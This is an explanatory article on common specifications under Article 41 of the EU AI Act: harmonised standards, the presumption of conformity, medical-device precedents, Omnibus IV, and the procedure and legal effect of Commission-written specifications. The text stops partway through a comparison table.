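# Common specifications under Article 41 of the EU AI Act

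## What harmonised standards do and why the AI Act depends on them

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its heaviest technical duties concern "high-risk" AI systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software, credit scoring and AI safety components in robot-assisted surgery as examples. The duties fall mainly on the provider, the company or body that develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name.

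The Act words these duties broadly. For the detail, it relies on technical standards that private standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. If those standards never arrive or turn out to be inadequate, Article 41 allows the Commission to write substitute rules itself, known as common specifications.

### The law sets the goal and the standard supplies a method

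EU legislators took this division of labour from product law. Before 1985 they wrote detailed technical rules into legislation, a practice that the Commission official Deli-Vidács (2024) calls the "Old Approach" in *The Blue Guide*. Under the "New Approach" of 1985, according to a European Ombudsman document on AI Act standard-setting, legislators set only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to harmonised standards. For instance, a law on machinery can require guards that keep hands away from moving parts and leave the width of the gap to a standard. In 2008 the EU built on this approach with the New Legislative Framework (NLF), the model the AI Act follows. The NLF added common rules on how to check products before sale, how to accredit the checkers and how authorities police the market afterwards.

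The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), usually known as the Standardisation Regulation, defines a harmonised standard as a European standard that a European standardisation organisation has adopted, at the Commission's request, for the application of EU harmonisation legislation. The three such organisations are CEN, CENELEC for electrotechnical matters and ETSI for telecommunications. Compliance with any standard is "not compulsory" under the Regulation, so a company may ignore a harmonised standard and meet the law some other way.

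### From request to Official Journal

The draft standard prEN 18286, on quality management systems for AI providers, is a useful one to follow.

A harmonised standard begins with a standardisation request, in which the Commission sets out what the standard must cover and by when. The Commission first consults the standards organisations and EU-funded stakeholder groups, and a committee of member states votes on the request. For the AI Act, Article 40 also requires the Commission to consult the European AI Board and an advisory forum. According to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, the Commission adopted its AI request in May 2023, about a year before the Act became law. The request covered ten areas, including quality management.

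The standards organisations then have one month to accept or refuse. Under a reform that legislators agreed in 2022, only national standards bodies may make this decision and approve new work items and the finished standard. The Commission reasoned that these bodies are best placed to run an inclusive process with due respect for EU values, as EUbusiness reported in *EU agrees upgrade for European standardisation system* (2022). If the organisations refuse, the request goes no further. CEN and CENELEC accepted the AI request.

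JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Its experts come from industry, academia and civil society and join through their national standards bodies. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, Commission officials attend as observers and do not draft. Their job is to spot quality problems early and keep the text in line with the Act.

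Most of the time goes into drafting. The participants have to reach consensus, and the JRC found that they struggled even to agree on which work items to open and what each should cover. Adopting existing international standards would be quicker, but they often have a different purpose. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, does not match the quality management system that the Act requires, so the Commission asked for a new document. According to the JRC, international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using the AI, whereas the Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

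A copyright dispute with ISO and IEC is a second obstacle to borrowing. Kommerskollegium, Sweden's National Board of Trade, reported in *Common Specifications* (2025) that, because of the dispute, the Commission had received no harmonised standards based on ISO or IEC texts for citation since March 2024.

Once a draft is mature, it goes out for public enquiry, and national bodies have to give interested parties access to it and a chance to comment. prEN 18286 reached this stage on 30 October 2025, the first of the AI Act standards to do so, according to a copy of a Commission page on Longterm Wiki. That was nearly two and a half years after the request. The drafters then work through the comments, and the national bodies vote on whether to adopt the standard. EU grants for drafting are normally lump sums, which the EU pays only if the organisation adopts the standard within the period in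 the request.

Adoption by CEN and CENELEC does not by itself give a standard legal effect under the AI Act. The Commission, together with the standards organisations, checks the text against the request. For the AI standards, it also reviews whether the content is compatible with the Act, and an annex to each cited standard will map its clauses to the legal requirements. If the standard satisfies the requirements it aims to cover, the Commission must publish a reference to it in the Official Journal of the European Union "without delay". A finished standard can fail this assessment. It can also be delayed, because the Standardisation Regulation sets no fixed time limit for the assessment.

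Citation is not necessarily permanent either. If a member state or the European Parliament objects that a harmonised standard does not entirely satisfy the law, the Commission must decide whether to publish, restrict, keep or withdraw the reference.

### The presumption of conformity

Once a harmonised standard is cited in the Official Journal, authorities must presume that a product following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise. The German digital industry association Bitkom (2025) describes this presumption of conformity as a reversal of the burden of proof. A provider that has followed a cited standard does not have to prove from scratch that its method is good enough, because an authority that disagrees has to prove that the system falls short.

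Under Article 40, the presumption of conformity applies only "to the extent that" the standard covers a given requirement. A provider that follows a cited standard on data quality gets the presumption for the data rules but not for the human oversight rules. A provider that follows only part of a standard can claim the presumption for what that part covers.

prEN 18286 exposes an oddity in the drafting. Article 40(1) attaches the presumption to the high-risk requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act and to the obligations for general-purpose AI models. The duty to run a quality management system is in Article 17, which belongs to Section 3. On a literal reading, then, a standard for Article 17 gives no presumption under Article 40(1), even after citation. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), or AI Omnibus, added a paragraph to Article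 40(2) that does mention a presumption for Section 3. But that paragraph concerns standards for products that fall under the AI Act and another product law together, and the legislators left Article 40(1) as it was.

Article 40 also allows harmonised standards for general-purpose AI models, which developers use to build many different applications, but the Commission's 2023 request for standards did not cover these models. Their providers can instead use a code of practice, which helps them show compliance but carries no presumption of conformity.

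### What the high-risk requirements leave open

Most of the standards are for the requirements in Section 2. The table lists each requirement with what the JRC thinks a standard should add.

| Requirement | Article | What a standard should add |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | A process for finding and reducing risks to people, with tests of whether the measures work |
| Data and data governance | 10 | Criteria for choosing data-quality metrics, and the evidence to justify the choice |
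| Technical documentation | 11 | No separate item in the request; Annex IV of the Act lists the minimum contents |
| Record-keeping | 12 | A minimum set of events and data points to log, and rules for a logging plan |
| Transparency | 13 | The scope and structure of the information that users of the system receive |
| Human oversight | 14 | Rules for selecting oversight measures and testing whether they work |
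| Accuracy | 15 | Rules for selecting metrics and thresholds, and for measuring and reporting |
| Robustness | 15 | Criteria for selecting measures, and suitable conditions for testing them |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | Technical and organisational measures that fit the system's risks |

The accuracy requirement shows how little guidance the legal text alone gives an engineer. Under Article 15, a high-risk system must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. The provider must declare in the instructions for use the level of accuracy and the metrics used. Almost the only other provision on accuracy is that the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

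Suppose a company sells software that sorts 1,000 job applications, of which 100 come from suitable candidates. A program that rejects everybody is right 900 times, so it is 90% accurate by the simplest measure, even though it is useless. The engineer could instead measure the share of suitable candidates who get through, which here is zero, or compare the error rates for men and women. Nobody would call this program appropriate, but Article 15 contains no rule for choosing between these measures and no pass mark for any of them.

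The appliedAI Institute, in *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, also warns engineers that the Act does not clearly define these three terms. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Nolte, Rateike and Finck try to connect the legal terms for robustness and cybersecurity with those used in machine-learning research, partly to help standards writers.

A standard would not set the threshold for every system either. The JRC expects general rules on how to choose metrics and thresholds and how to document the choice, with more specific standards for some fields such as computer vision. The provider of the CV-sorting software would therefore still set its own threshold, but it would have an agreed procedure for doing so, and authorities could check its work against that procedure. The JRC also points out that a standard must contain requirements, not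 only guidance and recommendations, to support the presumption of conformity.

The human oversight rules are more concrete. Article 14 includes a stop button or similar procedure, and for certain biometric identification systems two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But the basic test is whether people can "effectively" oversee the system, and Article 14 gives no method for showing that they can. A provider would have to design an experiment to show, for example, that a tired recruiter on the two-hundredth CV of the day still notices when the ranking is wrong.

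### Complying without a cited standard

Once the high-risk rules apply, a provider must meet them even if no harmonised standard has been cited in the Official Journal. It can run its own tests, use an international standard or work from a draft European one. None of these gives it a presumption of conformity, so it must show in the technical documentation that its choices satisfy the Act. Two careful providers of similar products may well reach different answers, and neither can be sure that an authority will agree.

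The lack of harmonised standards also prevents some companies from using a cheaper procedure. Bitkom notes that under certain EU product laws, whether a manufacturer needs a notified body, an independent organisation designated to check products, depends on whether it has applied a cited standard. The AI Omnibus keeps this link for products that contain high-risk AI. Where a product law lets manufacturers who have applied harmonised standards skip third-party assessment, a manufacturer may do so only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the requirements in Section 2 of the AI Act. Standards for only accuracy and logging would not be enough. Kommerskollegium describes third-party assessment as costly and counts it among the main burdens that missing standards place on business.

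Although the standards are legally optional, Parliament and the Council treated them as close to indispensable. In the AI Omnibus, they moved the start of the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I. Their reasons included delays in the standards and in setting up national authorities.

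### Who writes common specifications

Common specifications are technical specifications that the Commission itself adopts to provide a way of complying with an EU law. Under Article 41 of the AI Act, a system that conforms to them has a presumption of conformity, as it would if it conformed to a cited standard.

The Commission, rather than CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for drafting a common specification, and it must consult the advisory forum while doing so. National governments then vote on the text in a committee of member states, whereas national standards bodies vote on a harmonised standard. After the vote, the Commission adopts the specification as an implementing act, a binding measure for applying an EU law uniformly. CEN and CENELEC have no veto, and Article 41 does not require consensus among industry, researchers and consumer groups. Kommerskollegium complains that it remains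 unclear who would take part in the drafting and how open the work would be.

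## How common specifications entered EU product law

Article 41 has its origins in the law on medical devices. In October 1998 the Parliament and the Council adopted Directive 98/79/EC on in vitro diagnostic devices, which are used to test blood and other samples. They kept the usual arrangement of essential requirements and harmonised standards for most of these tests, but also gave the Commission the power to adopt "common technical specifications" for a short list of high-stakes tests, including those for HIV, hepatitis and blood groups.

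The recitals of the directive describe this as an exception to the general principles. Authorities in some member states were already writing their own specifications for the tests used on donated blood and organs, and the EU wanted to replace them with one common set. The original reason for common specifications therefore had little to do with late or inadequate standards.

The Commission adopted the specifications in May 2002, in Decision 2002/364/EC. They set numerical thresholds, which the AI Act's accuracy requirement lacks. The maker of an HIV screening test had to try it on 5,000 blood donors, and at least 99.5% of the uninfected donors had to test negative. A manufacturer could depart from the specifications only for good reason and with a solution that was at least equivalent.

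### Medical devices and the time it took

In April 2017 the Parliament and the Council replaced the older medical directives with the Medical Devices Regulation and a sister regulation on in vitro diagnostics. Article 9 of each turned the exception into a general power. The Commission may adopt common specifications where no harmonised standards exist, where the relevant ones "are not sufficient", or where it needs to address public health concerns. It must consult a group of national experts but need not ask the standards bodies for a standard first. As under the 1998 directive, manufacturers must follow the specifications unless they can justify an equivalent solution.

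The Commission adopted three sets of specifications under these regulations between 2020 and 2022. The table also includes the 2002 decision and shows the time elapsed since the adoption of each parent law.

| Specifications | Parent law | What they cover | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision 2002/364/EC, May 2002 | Directive 98/79/EC, October 1998 | Tests for HIV, hepatitis, blood groups and similar markers | 3 years 6 months |
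| Implementing Regulation 2020/1207, August 2020 | Medical Devices Regulation, April 2017 | Reprocessing of single-use devices | 3 years 4 months |
| Implementing Regulation 2022/1107, July 2022 | In vitro diagnostics regulation, April 2017 | Certain tests in the highest risk class | 5 years 3 months |
| Implementing Regulation 2022/2346, December 2022 | Medical Devices Regulation, April 2017 | Products without a medical purpose, such as dermal fillers | 5 years 8 months |

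The reprocessing rules apply to hospitals that clean and reuse single-use devices, in countries that allow it. A hospital has to check whether a device is suitable, set the maximum number of reprocessing cycles, validate its cleaning and sterilisation methods and track each device. Because these rules govern processes, they are probably the closest of the four to what an AI specification on risk management or logging would look like.

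The diagnostics rules of 2022 are closer to the old blood-test decision. They set performance criteria for tests for HIV, hepatitis, syphilis and SARS-CoV-2, among others. The specifications came almost six weeks after the parent regulation started to apply on 26 May 2022, although transitional periods reduced the effect of the delay for tests already on the market.

The last set had the most serious delay. It covers six groups of products that resemble medical devices but have no medical purpose, including coloured contact lenses, dermal fillers, liposuction equipment and lasers for hair removal. The legislators had given the Commission until May 2020 to adopt the specifications and extended the deadline by a year during the pandemic. The Commission missed the extended deadline by 18 months. The legislators had made the Medical Devices Regulation's start date for these products depend on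 the specifications, so it did not apply to them until June 2023.

The Commission puts the average time to develop a standard at six years, as EUbusiness reported in *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). All four sets of specifications took less time, though two were only slightly faster. The comparison is inexact because the times in the table include any months before drafting began. Three of the four sets were also prepared partly or wholly during the pandemic years, which may have slowed them. On the other hand, the Commission could base the 2022 diagnostics rules on its own 2002 decision, and no comparable text exists for AI.

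At the pace of the fastest of these precedents, counted the same way from the AI Act's adoption in June 2024, AI specifications would arrive in late October 2027, about five weeks before the first high-risk rules apply. At the slowest pace, they would arrive in early 2030. Four cases are a small sample, and the Commission might move faster under pressure, but the medical precedents give little reason to see common specifications as a quick solution.

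### Stricter conditions in later laws

When the legislators brought the tool into other product laws, they narrowed it. The Machinery Regulation of June 2023 and the Cyber Resilience Act of October 2024, which sets security rules for products with digital elements, have almost the same clause. The Commission may adopt common specifications only if two conditions hold:

- It has requested a harmonised standard, and the standards organisations have refused the request, missed the deadline or delivered something that does not comply with the request.
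- The Official Journal contains no reference to a harmonised standard for the requirement in question, and the Commission does not expect to publish one within a reasonable period.

Suppose the Commission has requested a standard on the safety of self-driving forklifts and CEN is a year late. That delay meets the first condition. But if CEN has finished the text and the Commission expects to cite it in two months, the second condition is not met and the Commission has to wait. Under Article 9 of the Medical Devices Regulation, it could have adopted common specifications without requesting a standard, as long as it judged the existing standards insufficient.

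Both laws also require the Commission to tell the committee of member states that it believes the conditions are met, and to consult stakeholders while drafting the specifications. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard for the same requirements, it must repeal the overlapping specifications. The legislators meant common specifications to be a temporary, exceptional solution when the standards process has stalled. Article 41 of the AI Act, adopted between the two laws, follows the same pattern but adds a ground concerning fundamental rights.

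In a joint statement of July 2025, the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) and its co-signatories asked for the stricter wording of the Machinery Regulation to be the model for any law that includes common specifications.

By September 2025, ten sectoral acts already provided for common specifications, according to Kommerskollegium's count. Legislators had written each clause for its own sector, so a manufacturer whose product fell under two laws could find this fallback in only one of them, or in both with different conditions.

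### The Public.Resource.Org judgment and the dispute with ISO and IEC

A court case about access to harmonised standards gave the Commission a new reason to want common specifications. In 2018 two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards. Three concerned toys, and the fourth was a test method for nickel released by products that touch the skin. The Commission refused, to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies that sell these documents. The EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021.

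On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment and annulled the Commission's refusal. It reasoned that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of the legal effects that EU legislation gives them, and that people need to be able to read the law to check whether others comply with it. The Court therefore found an overriding public interest in disclosure and held that commercial interests did not justify the refusal. It did not decide whether copyright can protect harmonised standards at all.

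The problem for ISO and IEC, the international standards organisations, went beyond the four documents. Under the Vienna and Frankfurt agreements, CEN and CENELEC can adopt ISO and IEC texts as European standards. If a European version becomes a harmonised standard and anyone can obtain it for free, customers have less reason to buy the international original, which ISO and IEC also sell outside Europe.

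ISO and IEC took the Commission to court. According to Kommerskollegium, copyright restrictions have also kept the standards organisations from passing standards based on ISO and IEC texts to the Commission, which explains the gap in citations since March 2024. It also cites a Commission staff document in which officials warn that the missing standards are already undermining the single market.

Common specifications avoid part of this problem. The Commission publishes them in the Official Journal, where anyone can read them for free, and it does not need ISO, IEC or CEN to supply a document. Kommerskollegium thinks the judgment and the missing standards have made the Commission more inclined to use common specifications, which it had first presented as a narrow fallback.

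Common specifications avoid the copyright question only if the Commission writes its own text. If it copies an ISO method into a common specification, the question arises again, and is perhaps more serious, because the Commission itself would be publishing the material. If it avoids ISO and IEC material, it has to depart from the methods manufacturers already use worldwide. Kommerskollegium regards this problem as unresolved.

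### Omnibus IV

The political case for common specifications changed at about the same time. The Commission first linked them to competitiveness in January 2025, according to KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation. In May 2025 the Commission listed slow standard-setting among the ten worst barriers in the single market, which it called the "Terrible Ten". That month it also proposed Omnibus IV, a package of amendments to existing laws.

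In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), one of two parallel texts on the subject, the European Commission sought a uniform fallback to give businesses legal certainty when harmonised standards "do not exist, are not available, are not sufficient", or when there is an urgent need. It wanted each law that did not yet provide for common specifications to include the same definition, legal effect, conditions and adoption procedure for them.

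Kommerskollegium counts sixteen of these laws. Thirteen are directives on products such as lifts, radio equipment, pressure equipment and recreational craft. The other three are regulations on cableways, protective equipment and gas appliances. The package does not amend the AI Act on this point, so Article 41 stays as it is. Some of the sixteen laws cover products that can contain high-risk AI, so the maker of a lift with an AI safety component could one day use one common specification for the lift and another for the AI.

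The grounds in the Commission's explanation are broader than those in the Machinery Regulation. The terms "not sufficient" and "urgent need" leave much to the Commission's judgement. Kommerskollegium criticised the conditions as vague and pointed out that the proposal did not explicitly require the Commission to consider harmonised standards first.

Parliament's internal market committee tried to tighten the text in February 2026. The European Parliament's *Amending certain Regulations as regards digitalisation and common specifications (Omnibus IV)* (2026) summarises the committee's report, which allows common specifications where no harmonised standard exists, where a standards organisation has not accepted the request, or where the standards are late or do not meet the request. The Commission could adopt them to address an urgent concern about non-compliant products only as a "last resort".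 According to the European Parliament, the committee's report on the parallel directive adds the condition that other measures cannot adequately deal with the concern.

The committee also wanted Parliament to have a say after a specification was adopted. If Parliament thinks a specification does not entirely satisfy the essential requirements, it can send the Commission a detailed explanation, which the Commission must assess. The Commission may then amend the specification but does not have to, so this power is much weaker than a veto.

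Under the committee's last limit, the Commission would have the new powers only until a revised Standardisation Regulation entered into force. The committee thus treated Omnibus IV as a stopgap and left the permanent rules to the reform of the whole standardisation system.

According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, member states agreed their position in September 2025, and their negotiators reached a provisional deal with Parliament on 9 June 2026. European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026) describes the deal as building "greater safeguards" into the system for common specifications. Parliament approved it on 24 November 2026. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Imprese* gives the votes as 622 to 2 for the regulation, with 38 abstentions, and 627 to 4 for the directive, with 36 abstentions.

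The Council still has to adopt both texts formally. The regulation will apply 30 months after it enters into force, and member states will have 24 months to write the directive into national law. If the Council acts in early 2027, the regulation will apply from about the middle of 2029. If the 30 months also cover the clauses on common specifications, and if the negotiators kept the committee's end date, a new Standardisation Regulation could end the Commission's powers under the regulation before the Commission has ever used them.

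### The October 2026 proposal

The Commission proposed a new regulation on 6 October 2026. It would repeal the Standardisation Regulation of 2012, according to *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, an analysis by Adach (2026) for the open-source think tank OpenForum Europe. Adach lists the arrival of common specifications in EU law among the 2012 Regulation's problems, along with uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards and the question of who can read them.

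The Commission says it wants to clarify the use of common specifications as a "targeted fallback measure", EUbusiness reported. That language is closer to the Machinery Regulation than to the Commission's own text for Omnibus IV. Most of the proposal would reduce the need for this fallback. The Commission would set clearer deadlines for the standards it requests and make more use of technical specifications from outside the European system. Other standards developers could help with urgent or highly specialised work. The Commission expects these measures to cut the average development time from six years to four.

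The proposal would also allow "interim deliverables" to support conformity while the full standard is being prepared. For a provider waiting for a late AI standard, this could matter more than the new wording on common specifications, depending on how much legal weight an interim text has. The Commission also wants to put standards developed under EU law into free repositories, in line with the Court's rulings. That would resolve access for readers, but it would not by itself persuade ISO and IEC to supply their texts.

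EUbusiness does not list any change to the AI Act among the proposal's main points. A general clause on common specifications would probably not displace Article 41 unless legislators expressly amended or repealed it, because EU courts normally apply a specific rule ahead of a general one. Repealing the 2012 Regulation would still affect the AI Act slightly, since the Act refers to it for standardisation requests and citation in the Official Journal. EU legislators usually add a clause that redirects old references to the new law.

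The timing also makes an early change to Article 41 unlikely. Parliament and the Council have only begun to examine the proposal and can rewrite any part of it. Omnibus IV, a narrower and far less contested proposal, took 18 months from the Commission's proposal to Parliament's final vote. At the same pace, Parliament would hold its final vote on the new Standardisation Regulation in April 2028, four months after the first high-risk rules start to apply.

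## When Article 41 applies and what it does

Article 41, as Parliament and the Council adopted it in 2024, is much narrower than the clause the European Commission proposed in April 2021. Under the proposal, the Commission could have adopted common specifications if harmonised standards did not exist, if it considered the existing ones insufficient, or if it saw a need to address specific safety or fundamental rights concerns. It would not have had to ask CEN and CENELEC for a standard first, or to repeal its specification once a standard was available.

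The legislators kept common specifications but added conditions. They removed the safety ground and kept the fundamental rights ground only as a complaint about a standard that the Commission has already requested. An undated draft of Article 41 from the negotiations has the conditions in almost their final form, with a bracketed placeholder for the reference to general-purpose AI models. The negotiators had apparently settled the conditions before they finished the rules on those models.

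### The conditions

The Commission may adopt common specifications under Article 41(1) only if all of the following hold:

- It has requested a harmonised standard for the requirements concerned.
- None of the standards organisations accepted the request, or the standards missed its deadline, "insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns" or do not comply with the request.
- The Official Journal contains no reference to a harmonised standard covering the requirements, and the Commission does not expect to publish one "within a reasonable period".

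A missed deadline is the easiest failure to check because the request contains a date, but the Commission sets that date and can move it. In June 2025, after CEN and CENELEC had reported "significant delays", the Commission replaced its 2023 request with the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) and gave them until 31 August 2025.

*Recital 121* also qualifies this ground. It describes common specifications as an "exceptional fall back solution". Under the recital, if a standard is late because it is technically complex, the Commission should take that into account before contemplating a specification. In 2025 the Commission gave this reason for the new deadline, describing the subject matter as "technically complex and novel". A recital cannot override an article, but EU courts use recitals to interpret the law, so the Commission would need to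 answer this point.

The Act neither defines the fundamental rights ground nor sets a test for it. Suppose CEN delivers a standard on data quality that includes a method for comparing error rates between men and women but not between ethnic groups. The Commission could find this insufficient even if the standard fully complied with the request, because failure to comply with the request is a separate ground.

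The Commission can use the fundamental rights ground to adopt a common specification only before it cites the standard. If it later finds that the cited standard doesn't sufficiently address fundamental rights, it must first withdraw the reference. The Standardisation Regulation provides for this when a member state or Parliament objects to the standard. Under the 2021 proposal, the Commission could have adopted a specification alongside the cited standard.

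It is also unclear whether citing a standard for one requirement blocks common specifications for others. On a very literal reading, a cited standard on logging might block a common specification on accuracy, since both are requirements in Section 2. The better reading is probably that each requirement counts separately. Article 41(4) requires the Commission to repeal only the parts of a specification that cover "the same requirements" as the new standard, which would make little sense if a single citation blocked specifications for every requirement.

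The Act does not define "reasonable period" either. Two months would surely be reasonable, and five years would surely be too long. For periods in between, the answer presumably depends on when providers have to comply. A nine-month wait does little harm if the rules start to apply in a year, but a lot if they already apply.

The Commission first judges whether the conditions hold, and it can start drafting without the agreement of the standards organisations or the member states. The member states can still reject the finished text, and the Court of Justice can annul it. A national government can seek annulment without showing that the specification affects it, but companies and standards bodies face stricter rules on standing. EU courts usually give the Commission wide discretion in complex technical assessments, so a challenge over the "reasonable period" would probably be harder to win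 than one over the Commission's failure to make a request.

Article 41 lets the Commission adopt common specifications only for the high-risk requirements in Section 2 and the obligations for general-purpose AI models in Chapter V. The Commission's standardisation request also includes quality management under Article 17 and conformity assessment under Article 43, which are in other sections. The Commission therefore could not use Article 41 to replace prEN 18286, the draft standard on quality management, if that standard failed.

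### The procedure

Before preparing a draft, the Commission must inform the committee of member states set up under the Standardisation Regulation that it considers the conditions met. The committee does not vote at this stage.

While drafting, the Commission must consult the advisory forum, a body of outside experts and interest groups, but does not have to follow its advice. The forum had no members for almost two years after the Act entered into force. The Commission appointed them on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026), and the forum first met on 19 June. The EU's fundamental rights agency is one of five permanent members (FRA, 2026). CEN, CENELEC and ETSI are also permanent members, so the organisations whose standards had failed would advise on the common specifications that replace them. Another 174 members come from civil society, academia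 and industry.

Member states then vote in a different committee, the one set up under the AI Act itself. They use the "examination procedure", which works as follows:

- If a qualified majority is in favour, the Commission must adopt the specification. This takes at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.
- If a qualified majority is against, the Commission cannot adopt the text. It can amend it or take it to an appeal committee.
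- If there is no qualified majority either way, the Commission may normally adopt the text. It may not do so if a simple majority of governments opposes it, or if the measure concerns the protection of human health or safety. Some specifications for high-risk AI could well fall into that category.

Parliament has no vote on common specifications, but it can tell the Commission that a draft exceeds the Commission's powers. The Commission must then review the draft but may keep it unchanged.

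Article 41 sets no time limit for any of these steps. The Commission has been able to use the power since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, because the AI Omnibus, as published on EUR-Lex, postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 41 is in Section 5. The Commission can therefore adopt specifications well before providers have to meet the requirements they cover.

Under Article 41(6), a member state that thinks an adopted specification does not entirely meet the Act's requirements can send the Commission a detailed explanation. The Commission must assess it and, "if appropriate", amend the specification. This route is only for specifications that are too weak. A government that finds one too strict can object during the vote or go to court.

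When the Commission cites a harmonised standard, it must repeal the parts of any common specification that cover the same requirements. Article 41 provides no transition period for providers that have built their systems around the repealed parts. The Commission could presumably include one in the repealing act, and providers would have good reason to ask for it.

### Are common specifications mandatory?

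The Commission adopts common specifications by a binding legal act, so it is understandable that they are often described as binding, but the description is misleading about what a provider has to do. For example, *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*, from the civil society project CADE, calls them "binding technical requirements" and contrasts them with non-binding guidelines.

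A provider that follows all or part of a common specification gets the same presumption of conformity as it would from a cited harmonised standard.

A provider may also choose a different method, but Article 41(5) then requires it to "duly justify" that its technical solutions meet the Act's requirements to a level "at least equivalent thereto". "Thereto" most likely refers to the specification. A legal note on JD Supra, *Standardization for Compliance in the European Union's AI Act*, reads it the same way. Unlike the Medical Devices Regulation, the AI Act does not expressly require providers to follow the specification, only to justify an alternative.

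That duty still gives a common specification more force than a harmonised standard. Suppose the limit for a face recognition system is one false match in every 100,000 comparisons. If the limit were in a harmonised standard, a provider could argue that a higher rate is "appropriate" for its product because a guard checks every match. The provider would lose the presumption but would only have to satisfy the Act. If the limit were in a common specification, a provider that exceeded it would have to show that its system, including the guard, protects people at least as well as the limit would.

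Article 41 does not specify where the provider must set out its justification. The obvious place is the technical documentation, which must already describe how a provider that has not applied harmonised standards meets the requirements.

Article 41 does not appear in Article 99(4), the Act's main list of provisions whose breach can lead to a fine. For most providers, the larger risk is that they cannot justify their own solution and an authority then finds that the system breaches the high-risk requirements, which can lead to a fine. Under the AI Omnibus, however, the Commission's AI Office can fine companies whose systems it supervises directly for infringing any applicable provision of the Act. These include many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

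"Comply or justify" is therefore a better description than "mandatory". For some providers, though, the choice also determines whether they need an outside assessor.

### A face recognition system under Article 43

A company might sell software that recognises banned gamblers on casino cameras, in a country where the law permits this. The software is a remote biometric identification system, so it falls under point 1 of Annex III. Under Article 43, the company's options depend on which standards and specifications exist and whether it has applied them.

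If there is no standard and no common specification, the company cannot assess itself and must use a notified body, which assesses its quality management system and technical documentation. The company has no presumption of conformity, and the notified body can judge the system only against the broad wording of the Act.

**If the company follows a common specification**, it can choose between assessment by a notified body and "internal control", in which it checks its own quality management, documentation and design process. It is also presumed to comply with the requirements that the specification covers.

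A company that ignores a common specification needs outside assessment by a notified body, just as it would if no specification existed. It must also justify that its solution is at least equivalent to the specification, so it is arguably worse off than it would be without one.

Article 43(1) does not state whether a company can use internal control if it follows a specification that covers only some of the requirements, such as accuracy. The company has to use the standards or specifications to demonstrate compliance with "the requirements set out in Section 2", so the cautious reading is that the standards or specifications must cover all of those requirements. Until the Commission clarifies this, a company relying on partial coverage would take a risk by assessing itself.

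The rules for harmonised standards are more detailed than those for common specifications. A biometrics provider that applies only part of a harmonised standard must use a notified body. If the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, the provider needs a notified body only for the restricted part. Providers can normally choose any notified body, but for systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

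Providers of systems covered by points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include credit scoring and recruitment tools such as CV-sorting software, use internal control whether or not any standard exists. A common specification would give them a presumption of conformity if they followed it and require them to justify any departure, but they would still assess their own systems. The Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to these uses by a separate legal act.

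### AI in regulated products

For AI in products such as toys, lifts and medical devices, the provider follows the assessment procedure in the product's own law. A manufacturer that wants to skip third-party assessment must also have applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements in Section 2. The AI Omnibus reworded this part of Article 43(3) but kept that main condition.

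Suppose a ride-on toy car has an AI system that brakes before obstacles, and the system counts as high-risk. EU toy law allows the manufacturer to assess its own car if it has applied harmonised standards for all the safety requirements. If there are no standards or common specifications for the AI requirements, the manufacturer loses this option. A complete set of common specifications would restore the option.

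The legislators added two sentences that complicate this. The high-risk classification "does not affect the choice" of assessment procedure, and if the product law does not require a third-party procedure, manufacturers do not have to choose one only because the product contains high-risk AI. The toy manufacturer could therefore argue that it never needs a notified body for the AI. But the legislators kept the condition about Section 2 beside the new sentences, and in recital 20 they describe providers as relying on harmonised standards to comply with both the product law and the AI Act. The manufacturer would be safer assuming it needs the AI standards or specifications as well.

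The AI Omnibus removed machinery from the group of products to which the high-risk requirements apply directly. Instead, the Commission must write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards or specifications, a system that complies with a common specification under Article 41 also gets a presumption of conformity under the Machinery Regulation.

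### General-purpose AI models

Article 41 covers the obligations of all providers of general-purpose AI models and the additional obligations for models with systemic risk. In practice, the Commission cannot adopt common specifications for these models unless it has requested a standard. Its June 2025 request covers only high-risk systems, as did the request it replaced. The Commission's FAQ also describes the standards under development as focused on high-risk systems. The AI Omnibus requires the Commission to make another request, but for standards that help companies comply with the high-risk rules and a product law together, not for general-purpose models.

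The Commission would therefore have to request a standard for these models, wait for one of the four failures and conclude that no citation was likely within a reasonable period. It can act faster under Article 56(9). If the AI Office finds the code of practice for general-purpose models inadequate, the Commission can adopt "common rules" for the same obligations after a vote by member states, without needing a failed standardisation request. However, these rules carry no presumption of conformity.

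### Codes of practice and guidelines

Codes of practice and guidelines are easy to confuse with common specifications because they also help providers comply. The table compares their legal effects with those of standards and common specifications.

| Instrument | Who is responsible | Presumption of conformity | If a provider takes another route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited harmonised standard | Standards organisations write it and the Commission cites it | Yes | It must show that it meets the Act |
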